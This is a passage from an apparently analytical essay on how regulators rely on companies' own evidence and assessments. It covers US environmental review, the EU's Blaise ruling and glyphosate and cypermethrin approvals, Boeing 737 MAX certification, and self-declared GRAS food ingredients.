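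*Seven County* concerned how widely an agency must look for environmental effects, and it didn't remove the duty to evaluate a sponsor's statement. Courts usually defer to agencies because of their expertise, which is the basis the Supreme Court gave in *Universal Camera* for respecting them. That reason weighs against deferring to an agency that adopts a sponsor's analysis unread, because the agency hasn't used its expertise. But a judge who defers too readily may never find out whether the agency read the analysis.

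### What evaluation takes when time is short

The environmental statute doesn't prevent an agency from approving a damaging project. The Supreme Court wrote in an older decision, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It therefore protects the public only if the agency has actually informed itself.

Suppose three officials have four months to review a 300-page statement on a new power line. They can't redo the fieldwork, but if the statement rates the damage to 40 wetlands as minor, they can visit eight of them, chosen at random. If the sponsor has understated the damage at ten of the 40, the chance that the officials will visit at least one of those ten is about 92%. If it has understated the damage at only one, the chance is 20%. Random spot checks are therefore likely to catch widespread understatement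 but can easily miss a single important error, so the officials should also visit a few sites on which the conclusion depends.

Officials who check a sample of those 40 wetlands will not find one that the sponsor left off the list. They also will not find a better route that the sponsor never considered, an omission that was one of the Second Circuit's worries about applicants' statements. Officials need to draw up their own list of alternatives before they read the sponsor's, and hear from local people while the route can still change. Neither step takes much money, but both have to happen early, which is hard if the agency first becomes seriously involved when the draft arrives.

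Agencies should also write down what they checked, what they changed and where they disagreed with the sponsor. A short memorandum on the disputed points gives even a deferential court something to test, which a certificate of independent evaluation does not. I would count an evaluation as independent only if it could have led the agency to a different conclusion. A statement may pass review unchanged because it was good, but if an agency never changed anything in 50 statements, it would be fair to doubt that anyone was evaluating them.

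### Whose science outsiders can check

Even careful officials miss flaws that outside scientists would catch, so it matters which studies outsiders can examine. Wagner and Michaels (2004), in *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, argue that American law scrutinizes publicly funded research more strictly than research by companies with a stake in the outcome, even though the companies' research is more likely to be biased.

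One federal law lets anyone request the data behind federally funded studies that agencies use in making rules, but it doesn't cover studies that companies pay for. Another lets people file complaints about the quality of information that agencies publish, but the rules for applying it exempt studies that companies submit to get a licence. Federal rules on scientific misconduct apply only to federally funded researchers. Scientists who had consulted for the lead industry used those rules to accuse Herbert Needleman, whose work on lead poisoning in children helped to end leaded petrol, but investigators cleared him.

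Companies could also keep their studies secret by claiming confidentiality. Under the rules that Wagner and Michaels describe, a company usually only had to stamp a document "confidential", and it faced no penalty for a baseless claim. An EPA official who wrongly released a trade secret risked a year in prison. A 1992 study found confidentiality claims in more than 90% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals. When EPA questioned such claims in the early 1990s, companies amended or withdrew more than 600 of them. Claims fell by as much as 50 to 60% where companies had to justify them in advance.

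Industry representatives admitted to government auditors that companies made improper confidentiality claims, but said that the chemicals law existed to inform EPA, not to spread data to other organisations. They also argued that a competitor could work out a secret formula from pieces of information that seemed harmless separately. Wagner and Michaels answer that a long report commissioned by the chemical industry gave no example of such harm. They also quote the pesticide makers' trade association, which complained that EPA's use of secret commercial models would turn its decisions into "black box" exercises, a complaint beekeepers could also make about a confidential bee study.

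A better reply is that the agency examines company studies more closely. Wagner and Michaels concede much of this, at least for pesticides, where EPA prescribes the tests and may check the original data. At a National Academy of Sciences meeting in 2002, one participant objected that EPA let published papers "trump" manufacturers' data, although the papers met much lower standards of transparency and reproducibility.

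The charge is therefore stronger for scrutiny by outsiders than by officials, and weaker for pesticides than for most other products. It is also partly out of date, because in 2016 Congress began requiring chemical companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. But review by officials can't fully replace review by outsiders, because the public can't judge how good a confidential review was.

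### Who goes to court

Judges examine an agency's evidence only if somebody sues. For *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, a 2025 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, Parrillo searched court dockets for lawsuits that companies and trade associations brought against federal health and safety regulators, mainly between 2013 and 2021. Airlines, meat processors, nuclear plant operators, and makers of drugs, cars and children's products rarely challenged safety restrictions. This had been so for at least 25 years. Coal mine operators, power companies and trucking firms sued routinely, as did employers in general over workplace safety.

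Parrillo found that companies rarely sue an agency when they both expect to need its goodwill indefinitely and have commercial interests that match its mission, usually because the agency protects the companies' own customers. An airline benefits if passengers believe its regulator is strict, and looks bad if it fights that regulator over safety. Close ties alone don't prevent lawsuits. Coal companies deal with their regulator constantly and still sue it, since its rules protect miners rather than the people who buy coal.

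A company may avoid suing the agency that regulates it because the agency could damage its reputation. Parrillo allows that deference may also be part of the explanation, because a company has no reason to sue an agency that defers to it. But every rarely sued agency in the study had at times pressed its industry hard without provoking a lawsuit, so a lack of lawsuits does not by itself show that an agency has become lenient.

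In these industries, companies and officials mostly settle their disagreements without a judge. If the agency accepts a weak study, the company that submitted it won't complain. The challenge has to come from somebody like State Farm, an insurer with a financial interest in safer cars and the money for a long case, or the town of Durham, which had asked for free transcripts. Sometimes nobody comes forward in time. The Second Circuit found that the Federal Power Commission had also broken the law by approving the two uncontested lines from the Albany plant without writing an environmental statement for either. The court let both approvals stand, partly because nobody had objected to the lines or gone to court within the 60 days allowed.

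## The European Union's answer in the Blaise case

In September 2016 Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people went into shops in Ariège, in southern France, and damaged display cases and cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's Roundup. Prosecutors charged them with damaging other people's property. They argued that they had acted out of necessity, to warn shops and customers of a danger to health. The criminal court in Foix doubted whether European law protected the public well enough, and before ruling it put four questions to the European Union's highest court. One was whether approval can be impartial when applicants alone run the tests, may present the results in a biased way and face no independent counter-analysis.

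In October 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the French court's question in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually known as *Blaise*. The fifteen judges upheld the EU's pesticide regulation on every point. The American judges in *Greene County* had objected to an applicant writing the agency's analysis, but not to it supplying the evidence. The French court had gone further by questioning the applicant's studies themselves.

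### Precaution and the pesticide procedure

The defendants also relied on the precautionary principle, which lets public authorities act against a possible danger before anyone has established how real or serious it is. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the courts apply it to public health too. Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction?*, notes that EU law has no agreed definition of it. Most rulings allow authorities to take protective measures under the principle, but a few require them to. In *Blaise* the judges held that the principle requires legislators to ensure that, under pesticide law, the authorities have enough information to assess health risks properly.

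The maker of an active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or insect, applies to one member state, called the rapporteur. The maker's file must contain the full study reports and the peer-reviewed papers on side effects from the previous ten years. The rapporteur has 12 months to write a draft assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the draft, collects comments and adopts its own conclusion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. A first approval lasts at most ten years and a renewal at most 15.

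Farmers spray products that mix active substances with other ingredients, and each member state authorises those products separately. EU assessors therefore examine at least one typical product along with the substance.

### How the Court reasoned

The judges agreed with the French court that the applicant supplies the tests. They said this follows from the rule that the applicant must prove its product meets the legal criteria. In their view, that rule serves precaution because it means pesticides are not presumed to be harmless.

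The argument is somewhat incomplete, because the burden of proof doesn't settle who should run the tests. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, offers a more practical reason, that whoever profits should pay for the tests, but concedes that applicants may manipulate data and that the arrangement is far from ideal. Leonelli sees the main issue as whether the safeguards are good enough.

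The judges thought they were. They started with the quality of the tests. Applicants must state in the file who owns each study and who carried it out, and they must follow detailed data requirements, including good laboratory practice. Authorities may not rely on a study unless the applicant shows that a reliable institution did the work using accepted scientific methods. If the evidence is insufficient, the authorities must ask for more.

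The judges next considered the rapporteur's assessment, which the regulation requires to be independent, objective and transparent. They inferred that authorities must take account of relevant evidence that might contradict the applicant's studies. Authorities must also use the most reliable data and the latest international research, and may not "give in all cases preponderant weight" to what the applicant sent. This is the most demanding part of the ruling, but it covers only existing evidence and does not require anyone to produce more.

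If the applicant still hasn't proved its case, the authorities must refuse approval, and they don't need a second assessment to do it. The Commission can also review an approval at any time, and a member state must withdraw or amend a product's authorisation if the authorisation was based on false or misleading information. The judges concluded that legislators had not made a manifest error by not requiring a systematic counter-analysis.

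Authorities must refuse an application if the file leaves them in doubt, which explains why the judges considered a counter-analysis unnecessary. But a counter-analysis would be most useful when a flawed file raises no doubts. A study that used an insensitive strain of rat may look excellent, and the applicant's burden of proof is no safeguard if officials believe it has been met.

In such a case the public depends on contrary evidence from elsewhere. For new substances there usually isn't any, and Paulini quotes the European Parliament's observation that normally only the applicant's own studies are available. Older substances have a published literature, but the applicant must collect it. The judges counted this duty among the safeguards, but in the nine files that PAN Europe checked, applicants had not rated any study reporting serious harm as reliable.

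### The law on paper

The French court's doubts came largely from how the EU had approved glyphosate. The Court of Justice declined to consider them, holding that a law's validity depends on its provisions and not on what happened in one case. It also checked the law only for manifest error, a test that a poor law can pass, because legislators had to balance several aims in a technically complex field.

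Paulini objects that the judges said the law must give authorities enough information, but then asked only whether each provision seemed generally adequate. Paulini adds that they examined the regulation "in a vacuum", ignoring well-known problems with its use. For example, they could have asked how the procedure would expose an applicant that left out evidence of harm.

The best support for Paulini comes from another part of the judgment. The French court had asked whether the regulation exempts finished products from tests for cancer and other long-term harm. The judges said it doesn't, because authorities must check that the applicant's material rules out such harm, and cursory tests are not enough. They didn't ask whether authorities do this. Leonelli notes that the detailed data rules don't require anyone to assess a product's long-term toxicity. Seven years after the ruling, PAN Europe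 told the Commission in *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) that such assessments were systematically absent. PAN Europe is a campaign group and a frequent litigant, but if it is right, the judges upheld the regulation partly because of a check that authorities rarely make.

Leonelli defends the judges, arguing that in a challenge to legislation they can review what the law requires but not how well officials carry it out, and that fixing the practice is a job for politicians. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court in the case, thought the concerns about glyphosate would matter if they revealed "a systemic and fundamental failure" of the regulation. Paulini adds that striking the regulation down would have removed the legal basis for a large number of approved substances.

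Leonelli seems right about validity. A tax law remains valid even if inspectors neglect their work. But whether people should accept an approval as a proper public decision depends on what the officials did. *Blaise* shows that EU law requires an independent evaluation. Glyphosate is the case with the fullest record of whether the public gets one in practice.

### The glyphosate record

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The EU's assessors disagreed, and the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017. Germany was the rapporteur, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment had handled the health questions.

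In January 2019 Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist with the environmental group Global 2000, published a comparison of the German report with the manufacturers' application. Members of the European Parliament had commissioned the comparison. They classified 50.1% of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism, including verdicts on how relevant and reliable the studies were. The institute had also copied Monsanto's account of how the company evaluated the literature and presented it as a description of its own method. The institute replied that assessors normally adopt passages from an application after checking them.

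That is a fair defence of copied descriptions, since rewording details such as the number of mice in an experiment doesn't improve safety. It is a weaker defence of copied judgements that a study is unreliable, because readers can't tell whether the institute reached that judgement itself or merely didn't object to it. It also matters that the copying concerned the published literature, where an assessor is most likely to find evidence against the applicant. The judges in *Blaise* relied on assessors to weigh that evidence independently.

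The copying makes the institute's agreement with the applicant much weaker evidence than it seemed, but it doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, or even that the institute was wrong. A group of four other countries prepared the assessment for the next renewal, and EU agencies again found no health risk serious enough to prevent approval.

The controversy led the European Parliament to set up a special committee on pesticide approvals, which reported in 2018. According to Paulini, it found the EU's system one of the strictest in the world but concluded that both the regulation and its implementation needed improvement. Leonelli reports the committee's complaint that national authorities have too few staff and too little money. When these authorities assess products, they also rely too heavily on the EU's earlier assessment of the active substance. These findings come closer than the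 German report to the systemic failure that Sharpston had in mind, because a staff shortage affects every file and gives overloaded officials an obvious reason to copy from a well-written application.

Late in 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review in which Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Monsanto emails that emerged in American lawsuits in 2017 suggested that its employees had helped write the review without being named as authors. The journal's editor also objected that the review's conclusions on cancer rested on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other long-term studies existed. Earlier in 2025, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, said the review's acknowledgements had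 properly disclosed the company's role.

Regulators had access to the underlying studies, so the retraction of one review needn't change their conclusion. But the case weakens the assumption that published papers are a check on the applicant's file. If a company supplies the studies and also helps to write a review that endorses them, the review doesn't give officials an independent check. Officials can't allow for a conflict of interest they have no way of knowing about, and here the retraction came 25 years after publication.

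### Opening the files

Outsiders can catch some of what officials miss if they can see the studies. EFSA refused to release unpublished studies of glyphosate's toxicity and links to cancer to the toxicologist Anthony Tweedale and four members of the European Parliament, arguing that disclosure could harm the companies' commercial interests. EUbusiness' *Food agency must reveal glyphosate studies* (2019) reports that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled both refusals in March 2019. EU law gives the public a strong right to information about emissions into the environment, and farmers release glyphosate into the environment on purpose. The judges held that this right covers the effects of emissions as well as their quantities, and that it overrides commercial interests.

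The Court of Justice drew on the same right in *Blaise* to answer the French court's complaint about secrecy. It accepted that more openness might improve assessments by letting the public argue against an approval, but found that existing rules already gave people access to much of the file.

Legislators had gone further a few months earlier. A European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer once a million people have signed it, had called for a ban on glyphosate and for public authorities to commission and publish the safety studies. The Commission's answer became Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 2021. EFSA must now publish the studies behind an application without anyone having to request them and win a lawsuit. Before work starts on any study they commission to support an application, companies must notify EFSA of the study's title, scope and laboratory.

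Advance notification helps EFSA detect missing studies, which publication can't reveal, because a register lets it check the studies a company started against those it submitted. Laboratories in the EU must notify their studies too, so a company can't easily hide one by staying silent. But the duty covers only work meant to support an application, so a company can explore privately first and then register the study it expects to go well.

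The Commission may ask EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence, but only "in exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results", so the petitioners did not get publicly commissioned studies as a general rule. Paulini cites the legal scholars Alessandra Arcuri and Yogi Hendlin, who consider the regulation a first step but say it fails to meet the petitioners' demands.

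The restriction limits both how many substances are verified and which ones. Figures in PAN Europe's *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission* imply that the EU has about 450 approved active substances, so even ten verification studies a year would cover only about 2% of them. Because the condition is serious controversy, the money also tends to go to substances like glyphosate, which many scientists are already studying. A new insecticide that only its maker has tested will rarely cause controversy or produce conflicting results, so the Commission will rarely have grounds to verify the evidence for it. A few random checks would give companies more reason to be careful, because no company could predict which study EFSA would repeat.

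Publication also doesn't fully reveal the Commission's own part in approvals. Eccles and Brzeziński (2026), in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*, report that the General Court ruled in March 2026 that the Commission should have given the environmental law group ClientEarth documents about a pesticide approval. ClientEarth had gone to court in August 2021, more than four years earlier, and access that late is of little use to someone who wants to influence the decision.

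### When delay helps the applicant

*Blaise* rests on the idea that an applicant with inadequate evidence is refused approval. That holds for a new substance, which stays off the market until the company proves its case. But farmers are already using a substance that comes up for renewal, and if its approval is about to expire before the assessors finish, the Commission can extend it temporarily, provided the delay is beyond the applicant's control. Gaps in the company's data may then keep its product on sale for longer.

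PAN Europe counted 136 such extensions in 2021, covering about 30% of approved active substances. It blames incomplete applications and member states' failure to hire enough assessors. In November 2025 the General Court decided three cases about extensions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), they concerned the fifth extension for the fungicide boscalid, the sixth for the fungicide dimoxystrobin, and the fourth for glyphosate. The judges held that extensions must be exceptional and last only as long as the renewal procedure needs, so the Commission can't grant them automatically.

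The glyphosate ruling deals most directly with the applicant's role. In the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Fourth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025), the Commission argued that the companies had met every deadline, that requests for more information are normal, and that the volume of data showed the companies' diligence. The judges replied that an applicant can meet every deadline and still cause a delay by supplying inadequate data. The Commission had to examine what was missing and how much delay that had caused, and it hadn't properly done so. The judges didn't find that the companies had caused the delay.

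According to PAN Europe, a lawyer for the Commission said at the dimoxystrobin hearing that companies have no interest in submitting incomplete files. This is plausible for a company that expects to win, since renewal gives it more certainty than a string of short extensions. But a company that expects to lose has an interest in submitting an incomplete file, because it can keep selling the substance while its approval is extended. The extensions gave dimoxystrobin's makers years of extra sales before the Commission refused to renew its approval.

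The rulings have changed less than the winners hoped. PAN Europe complained in May 2026 that the Commission now justified each extension separately but still proposed extensions for large numbers of substances. Aurelia Stiftung, the German foundation that had won the glyphosate case, sued again in September 2026, and its *Glyphosat* (2026) accuses the Commission of refusing to carry out the judgment.

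### From the rules to their use

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on how authorities should apply the regulation, in cases that PAN Europe had brought over Dutch product authorisations. According to PAN Europe, the ruling means authorities must take the latest independent findings into account when they re-evaluate a pesticide. In *Blaise*, the Court had already asked authorities to use the latest research. The later ruling made it harder for them to treat official test guidance as conclusive when the science has since advanced.

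The most important sequel concerns cypermethrin, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. EFSA identified four critical areas of concern in 2018, but the Commission renewed the insecticide's approval in November 2021, with restrictions on its use. PAN Europe could challenge the renewal because a reform that year had given environmental groups a way to contest pesticide approvals before the EU courts. The General Court dismissed the case in February 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2024), the General Court reasoned that the Commission may impose measures that reduce a known risk to an acceptable level.

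In December 2025 the Court of Justice largely reversed that ruling. Its summary, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest February 2026* (2026), describes four faults, all of which concern evidence that the applicants or the Commission should have supplied:

- Nobody had shown that the batches of cypermethrin used in the environmental studies matched what the companies sell.
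- The Commission relied on measures to protect insects near sprayed fields without showing that they were realistic. PAN Europe says these assumed a 99% cut in the spray drifting off the field.
- Cypermethrin is a mixture of eight isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Applicants must state the proportions and the biological activity of each, but the Commission allowed them to send such information after the approval.
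- The rapporteur and EFSA had not examined the long-term toxicity of a product containing cypermethrin, and the Commission inferred from this that there was no problem.

On long-term toxicity, the judges repeated the principle from *Blaise* that nobody may presume a pesticide harmless. The principle had helped to uphold the regulation in 2019, but here it counted against a decision made under that regulation, because the Commission had treated a missing assessment as evidence of safety. The judges also criticised the General Court for not asking to see a confidential part of the rapporteur's file, which might have shown whether the Commission's claims about toxicity were true.

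This partly answers Paulini. Judges who test a law only as written can still enforce it later, when somebody challenges a particular decision, and *Blaise* described duties that PAN Europe could then enforce. But the remedy was weak, because the Court annulled parts of the European Commission's refusal to review the approval and left the approval itself in force. In its *Décision de la Commission relative à la demande de réexamen interne* (July 2026), the Commission conceded all four points and opened a review of whether cypermethrin meets the criteria.

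PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* calls this buying time. The Commission can reply that a review is the regulation's procedure for changing an approval, and that it lets assessors consider newer science. But more than four and a half years after the renewal, farmers could still use a substance whose safety the Commission admits it had not established. *Blaise* requires authorities to refuse an application in that situation, but if they wrongly grant it, the public bears the burden of any delay in correcting the mistake.

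The 2023 renewal of glyphosate, which runs until December 2033, will test the rest of *Blaise*. PAN Europe and five other groups asked the Commission to reconsider the renewal. The Commission refused in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice*, and the groups then sued. PAN Europe's *Next step* sets out their claim that EU bodies excluded or played down studies reporting harm for scientifically unsound reasons. If the judges take up that claim, they will have to decide how closely to check whether authorities really weighed the evidence that counted against an applicant. They are unlikely to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, because they review complex scientific judgements only for manifest errors.

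Three French associations brought a separate case. One of them, Agir pour l'Environnement, wrote in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (30 October 2026) that it was still waiting for the judgment, and complained that Bayer's lawyer had sat beside the Commission's at the hearing. PAN Europe likewise regards Bayer's support for the Commission in PAN Europe's own case as a sign that the renewal serves corporate interests. Such support is weak evidence of capture, because a company may reasonably defend an approval that it stands to lose, and would do so even if the regulator had evaluated the evidence with complete independence.

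The Commission has proposed to make many pesticide approvals unlimited in time. *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (Rhein-Zeitung, 30 September 2026) reported that member states opposed this, though they too wanted to relax some of the rules. Fewer renewals would free overworked assessors for the most important files. But an expiry date forces a company to prove its case again with current science. Without one, the substance stays on the market until an authority finds the time and evidence to reopen the approval.

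## When company staff do the regulator's assessing

The German institute that assessed glyphosate copied much of its text from the manufacturers, but its officials were still responsible for the result. In some industries, the law lets company employees do the assessing, and an American food company can decide on its own that an ingredient is safe.

A company informs a regulator when it supplies facts and arguments. It assesses when its staff judge whether those facts meet the legal standard, and it decides when its own judgement is enough to put a product into use. Different people can do these three jobs:

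| Product | Who supplies the facts | Who assesses them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isocycloseram in the United States | Syngenta | EPA | EPA |
| Design of the Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Aviation officials, and Boeing staff acting for them | Aviation officials |
| Food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or experts it hires | The manufacturer |

Officials still have to make up their own minds if a company only provides information, and if the company makes the decision, the public has at most agreed to let it. Legitimacy is harder to judge when company staff do the assessing, because the head of an agency nearly always relies on someone else's assessment when signing a decision. The assessor's working for the applicant matters less if officials can recognise and reject a bad assessment. If they can't, their signature adds nothing to the company's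 judgement, and the agency has made the decision only formally.

### Boeing employees acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of each new aircraft model and issue an airworthiness certificate for every plane. Congress allows it to delegate parts of both jobs. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", and its members may have to tell their own employer that a design fails.

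In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the latest version of a plane it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor set MCAS off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, until the pilots lost control. Another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

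The transport department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audited the certification and concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That is part of what makes the auditors' other findings worrying. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough, and FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance certifying aircraft with supervising the unit.

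The House committee's Democratic staff went further and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists their five main factors, including production pressure, a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among the people representing the FAA. One party's staff wrote the committee report, but the inspector general's audit supports their criticism of the unit's independence.

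Neither investigation shows that the FAA would have caught the flaw if it had delegated nothing. Its engineers would still have learned about MCAS from Boeing, and the House staff found that Boeing had planned to play the system down. An agency that delegates routine work and keeps the dangerous parts for itself has to know which parts those are, and the FAA was relying on Boeing for that information too.

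The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced even tests that the FAA ran itself. The tests, done in a simulator while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, measured how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails.

### What changed, and what Boeing does now

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each person a manufacturer appoints to its unit, and managers who interfere with these people's work face fines. The FAA may not delegate the assessment of critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers also have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

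The approval of a smaller model, the MAX-7, in August 2026 gives some idea of the effect. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilots' reactions and other new or safety-critical matters. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. This is the agency's own account, but specific changes it forced on the manufacturer are better evidence of independent assessment than a general assurance. The inspector general still lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One is that the FAA update its rule on modified versions of older aircraft, such as the MAX, which was the twelfth modified version of the 737.

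Meanwhile Boeing has regained other powers. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these planes on alternating weeks. After eight months of data the FAA judged that the two sides' findings were comparable, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued all the certificates for both models. These certificates confirm that a finished plane is safe and matches its approved design. They have little to do with whether the design itself is safe, and the problem with MCAS was its design. But Boeing's unit both assesses each plane and decides whether to certify it.

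Alternating weeks was a sensible trial, and few regulators have tried anything like it, but it provides weak evidence about rare faults. Suppose each side inspected 200 planes and one plane in 100 had a serious defect. The FAA would find about two. A Boeing team that missed half of the defects would find about one, and nobody could tell whether the difference was due to luck. A stronger trial would have had both sides inspect the same planes without seeing each other's results.

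The FAA justifies handing back the certificates by saying that its inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production. The January 2024 accident in which a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX supports this (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The plane was only a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its certificate. A final check by a public official is not much use if the fault is already hidden behind the cabin wall. But earlier inspection works only if the FAA does it well, and *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth) describes an inspector general's audit that found weaknesses in that work. Production has also sped up. Funk reports that the FAA's limit on MAX production rose from 38 planes a month to 47 by the summer of 2026.

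### Food companies that decide for themselves

American law has required FDA approval for food additives since 1958. Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), so that nobody would need permission to use vinegar or flour. But FDA has read the law as letting a manufacturer decide for itself that a substance is GRAS, even a new chemical, without telling the agency.

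Companies may notify FDA if they wish. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a proposed reform, counts 1,309 notices filed between 1998 and March 2025. FDA had finished with 1,215 of them:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| FDA stopped at the company's request | 231 | 19% |
| FDA found the basis insufficient | 23 | 2% |

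A company that withdraws its notice can still sell the ingredient. FDA doesn't know how many substances companies have never notified it about, but assumes the number is between 1,000 and 3,000. On top of these, a panel convened by the flavour industry's trade association has cleared 1,740 flavourings that FDA's regulations don't cover.

About a fifth of the completed notices ended without satisfying FDA. At the same rate, more than 400 of 2,000 ingredients that FDA has never seen would be doubtful. This rough estimate could be too high, because some companies may have withdrawn notices over fixable gaps in the paperwork, or too low, because companies that avoid FDA altogether may have weaker evidence than those that volunteer.

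*Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined who made the safety judgement in 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 30% of them, and an employee of a firm the manufacturer had hired made it in another 13%. An earlier study, described in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), put the share decided by employees at 22% for 1997 to 2012. The remaining notices in the 2023 study relied on expert panels, where seven people held 46% of the 732 seats. Companies choose the panels, and an expert who often found ingredients unsafe would presumably get fewer invitations, though some experts might be invited repeatedly because they are good at the job. Matouskova and her co-authors want tighter rules, and one of them worked for an environmental group.

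The secrecy is odd because an ingredient legally qualifies only if the data establishing its safety are public and experts generally accept that it is safe. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that experts generally accept a conclusion the company hasn't announced.

In August 2026 the health department, HHS, announced a proposal to make notification compulsory, with public comments open until 9 December. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that companies could still sell an ingredient before and during FDA's review, because FDA accepts that it has no power to require approval. FDA would consider a failure to notify when choosing which substances to investigate, but it doesn't claim that the failure would itself make a food illegal. For ingredients already on the market, companies could send a short form that need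 not explain why the ingredient is safe. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that at a webinar in October, FDA officials defended keeping the exemption from approval. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* predicts a significant legal challenge, so even this proposal may not survive.

Under the proposal, companies would still assess and decide, but they would also inform FDA, which has some value. FDA gave tara flour and caffeinated alcoholic drinks as examples of ingredients or uses that it learned about only once products were on sale or people had reported harm. A public list would also let outsiders raise objections. But FDA would have to act to get an ingredient off the market, whereas a pesticide can't be sold until EPA approves it.

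One could defend the present system as a democratic choice because an elected Congress wrote the exemption, but that defense would be stronger if Congress had clearly meant the exemption to cover new chemicals, or if shoppers knew the exemption existed. FDA notes in its own analysis that consumers assume the substances in their food are safe.

### The legal limit on private power

American constitutional law limits private parties' exercise of public power. A 1935 statute let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives agree on hours and wages that would bind the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

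In *U.S. Telecom v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may get facts and recommendations from outsiders, but can't let them decide unless Congress has authorised it. Congress had assigned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide when telephone companies must share parts of their networks with rivals, and the FCC had left much of that decision to state regulators. The judges added that an agency may not rubber-stamp an outsider's decision and call it advice.

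The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC requires telecoms companies to pay into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, for example in rural areas and schools. A private non-profit company, whose directors come largely from the industry and the groups that benefit, estimates every quarter how much the fund will need. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the company remains subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its directors, sets the rules it follows and can change its estimates. Under the FCC's rules, though, an estimate takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

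The certification of the 737 MAX would pass these tests fairly easily, because Congress had authorised the delegation and the FAA could overrule Boeing's unit or take the work back. The tests mostly don't apply to food companies' safety conclusions, because the law treats the companies as using an exemption rather than exercising FDA's power. Unlike the coal producers, a company that declares its own sweetener safe also doesn't bind its competitors, although it does affect everyone who eats the sweetener.

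Formal subordination is therefore not enough to keep a decision public, because officials also need enough skill to know when to disagree. It works reasonably well for the telecoms fund because the estimates are mostly arithmetic, and an FCC accountant who doubts one can redo it. An FAA engineer who doesn't understand MCAS can also reject Boeing's assessment, but has no basis for deciding which assessments to reject.

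Delegation can also erode that skill. Engineers learn to judge safety assessments largely by doing them, so an agency that delegates most of the work may find after some years that few of its staff could take it back. The FAA did take back the job of issuing Boeing's certificates, though only after two crashes, and kept it for the MAX for more than six years, which shows that its authority was real.

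### Secondment, hiring and standards committees

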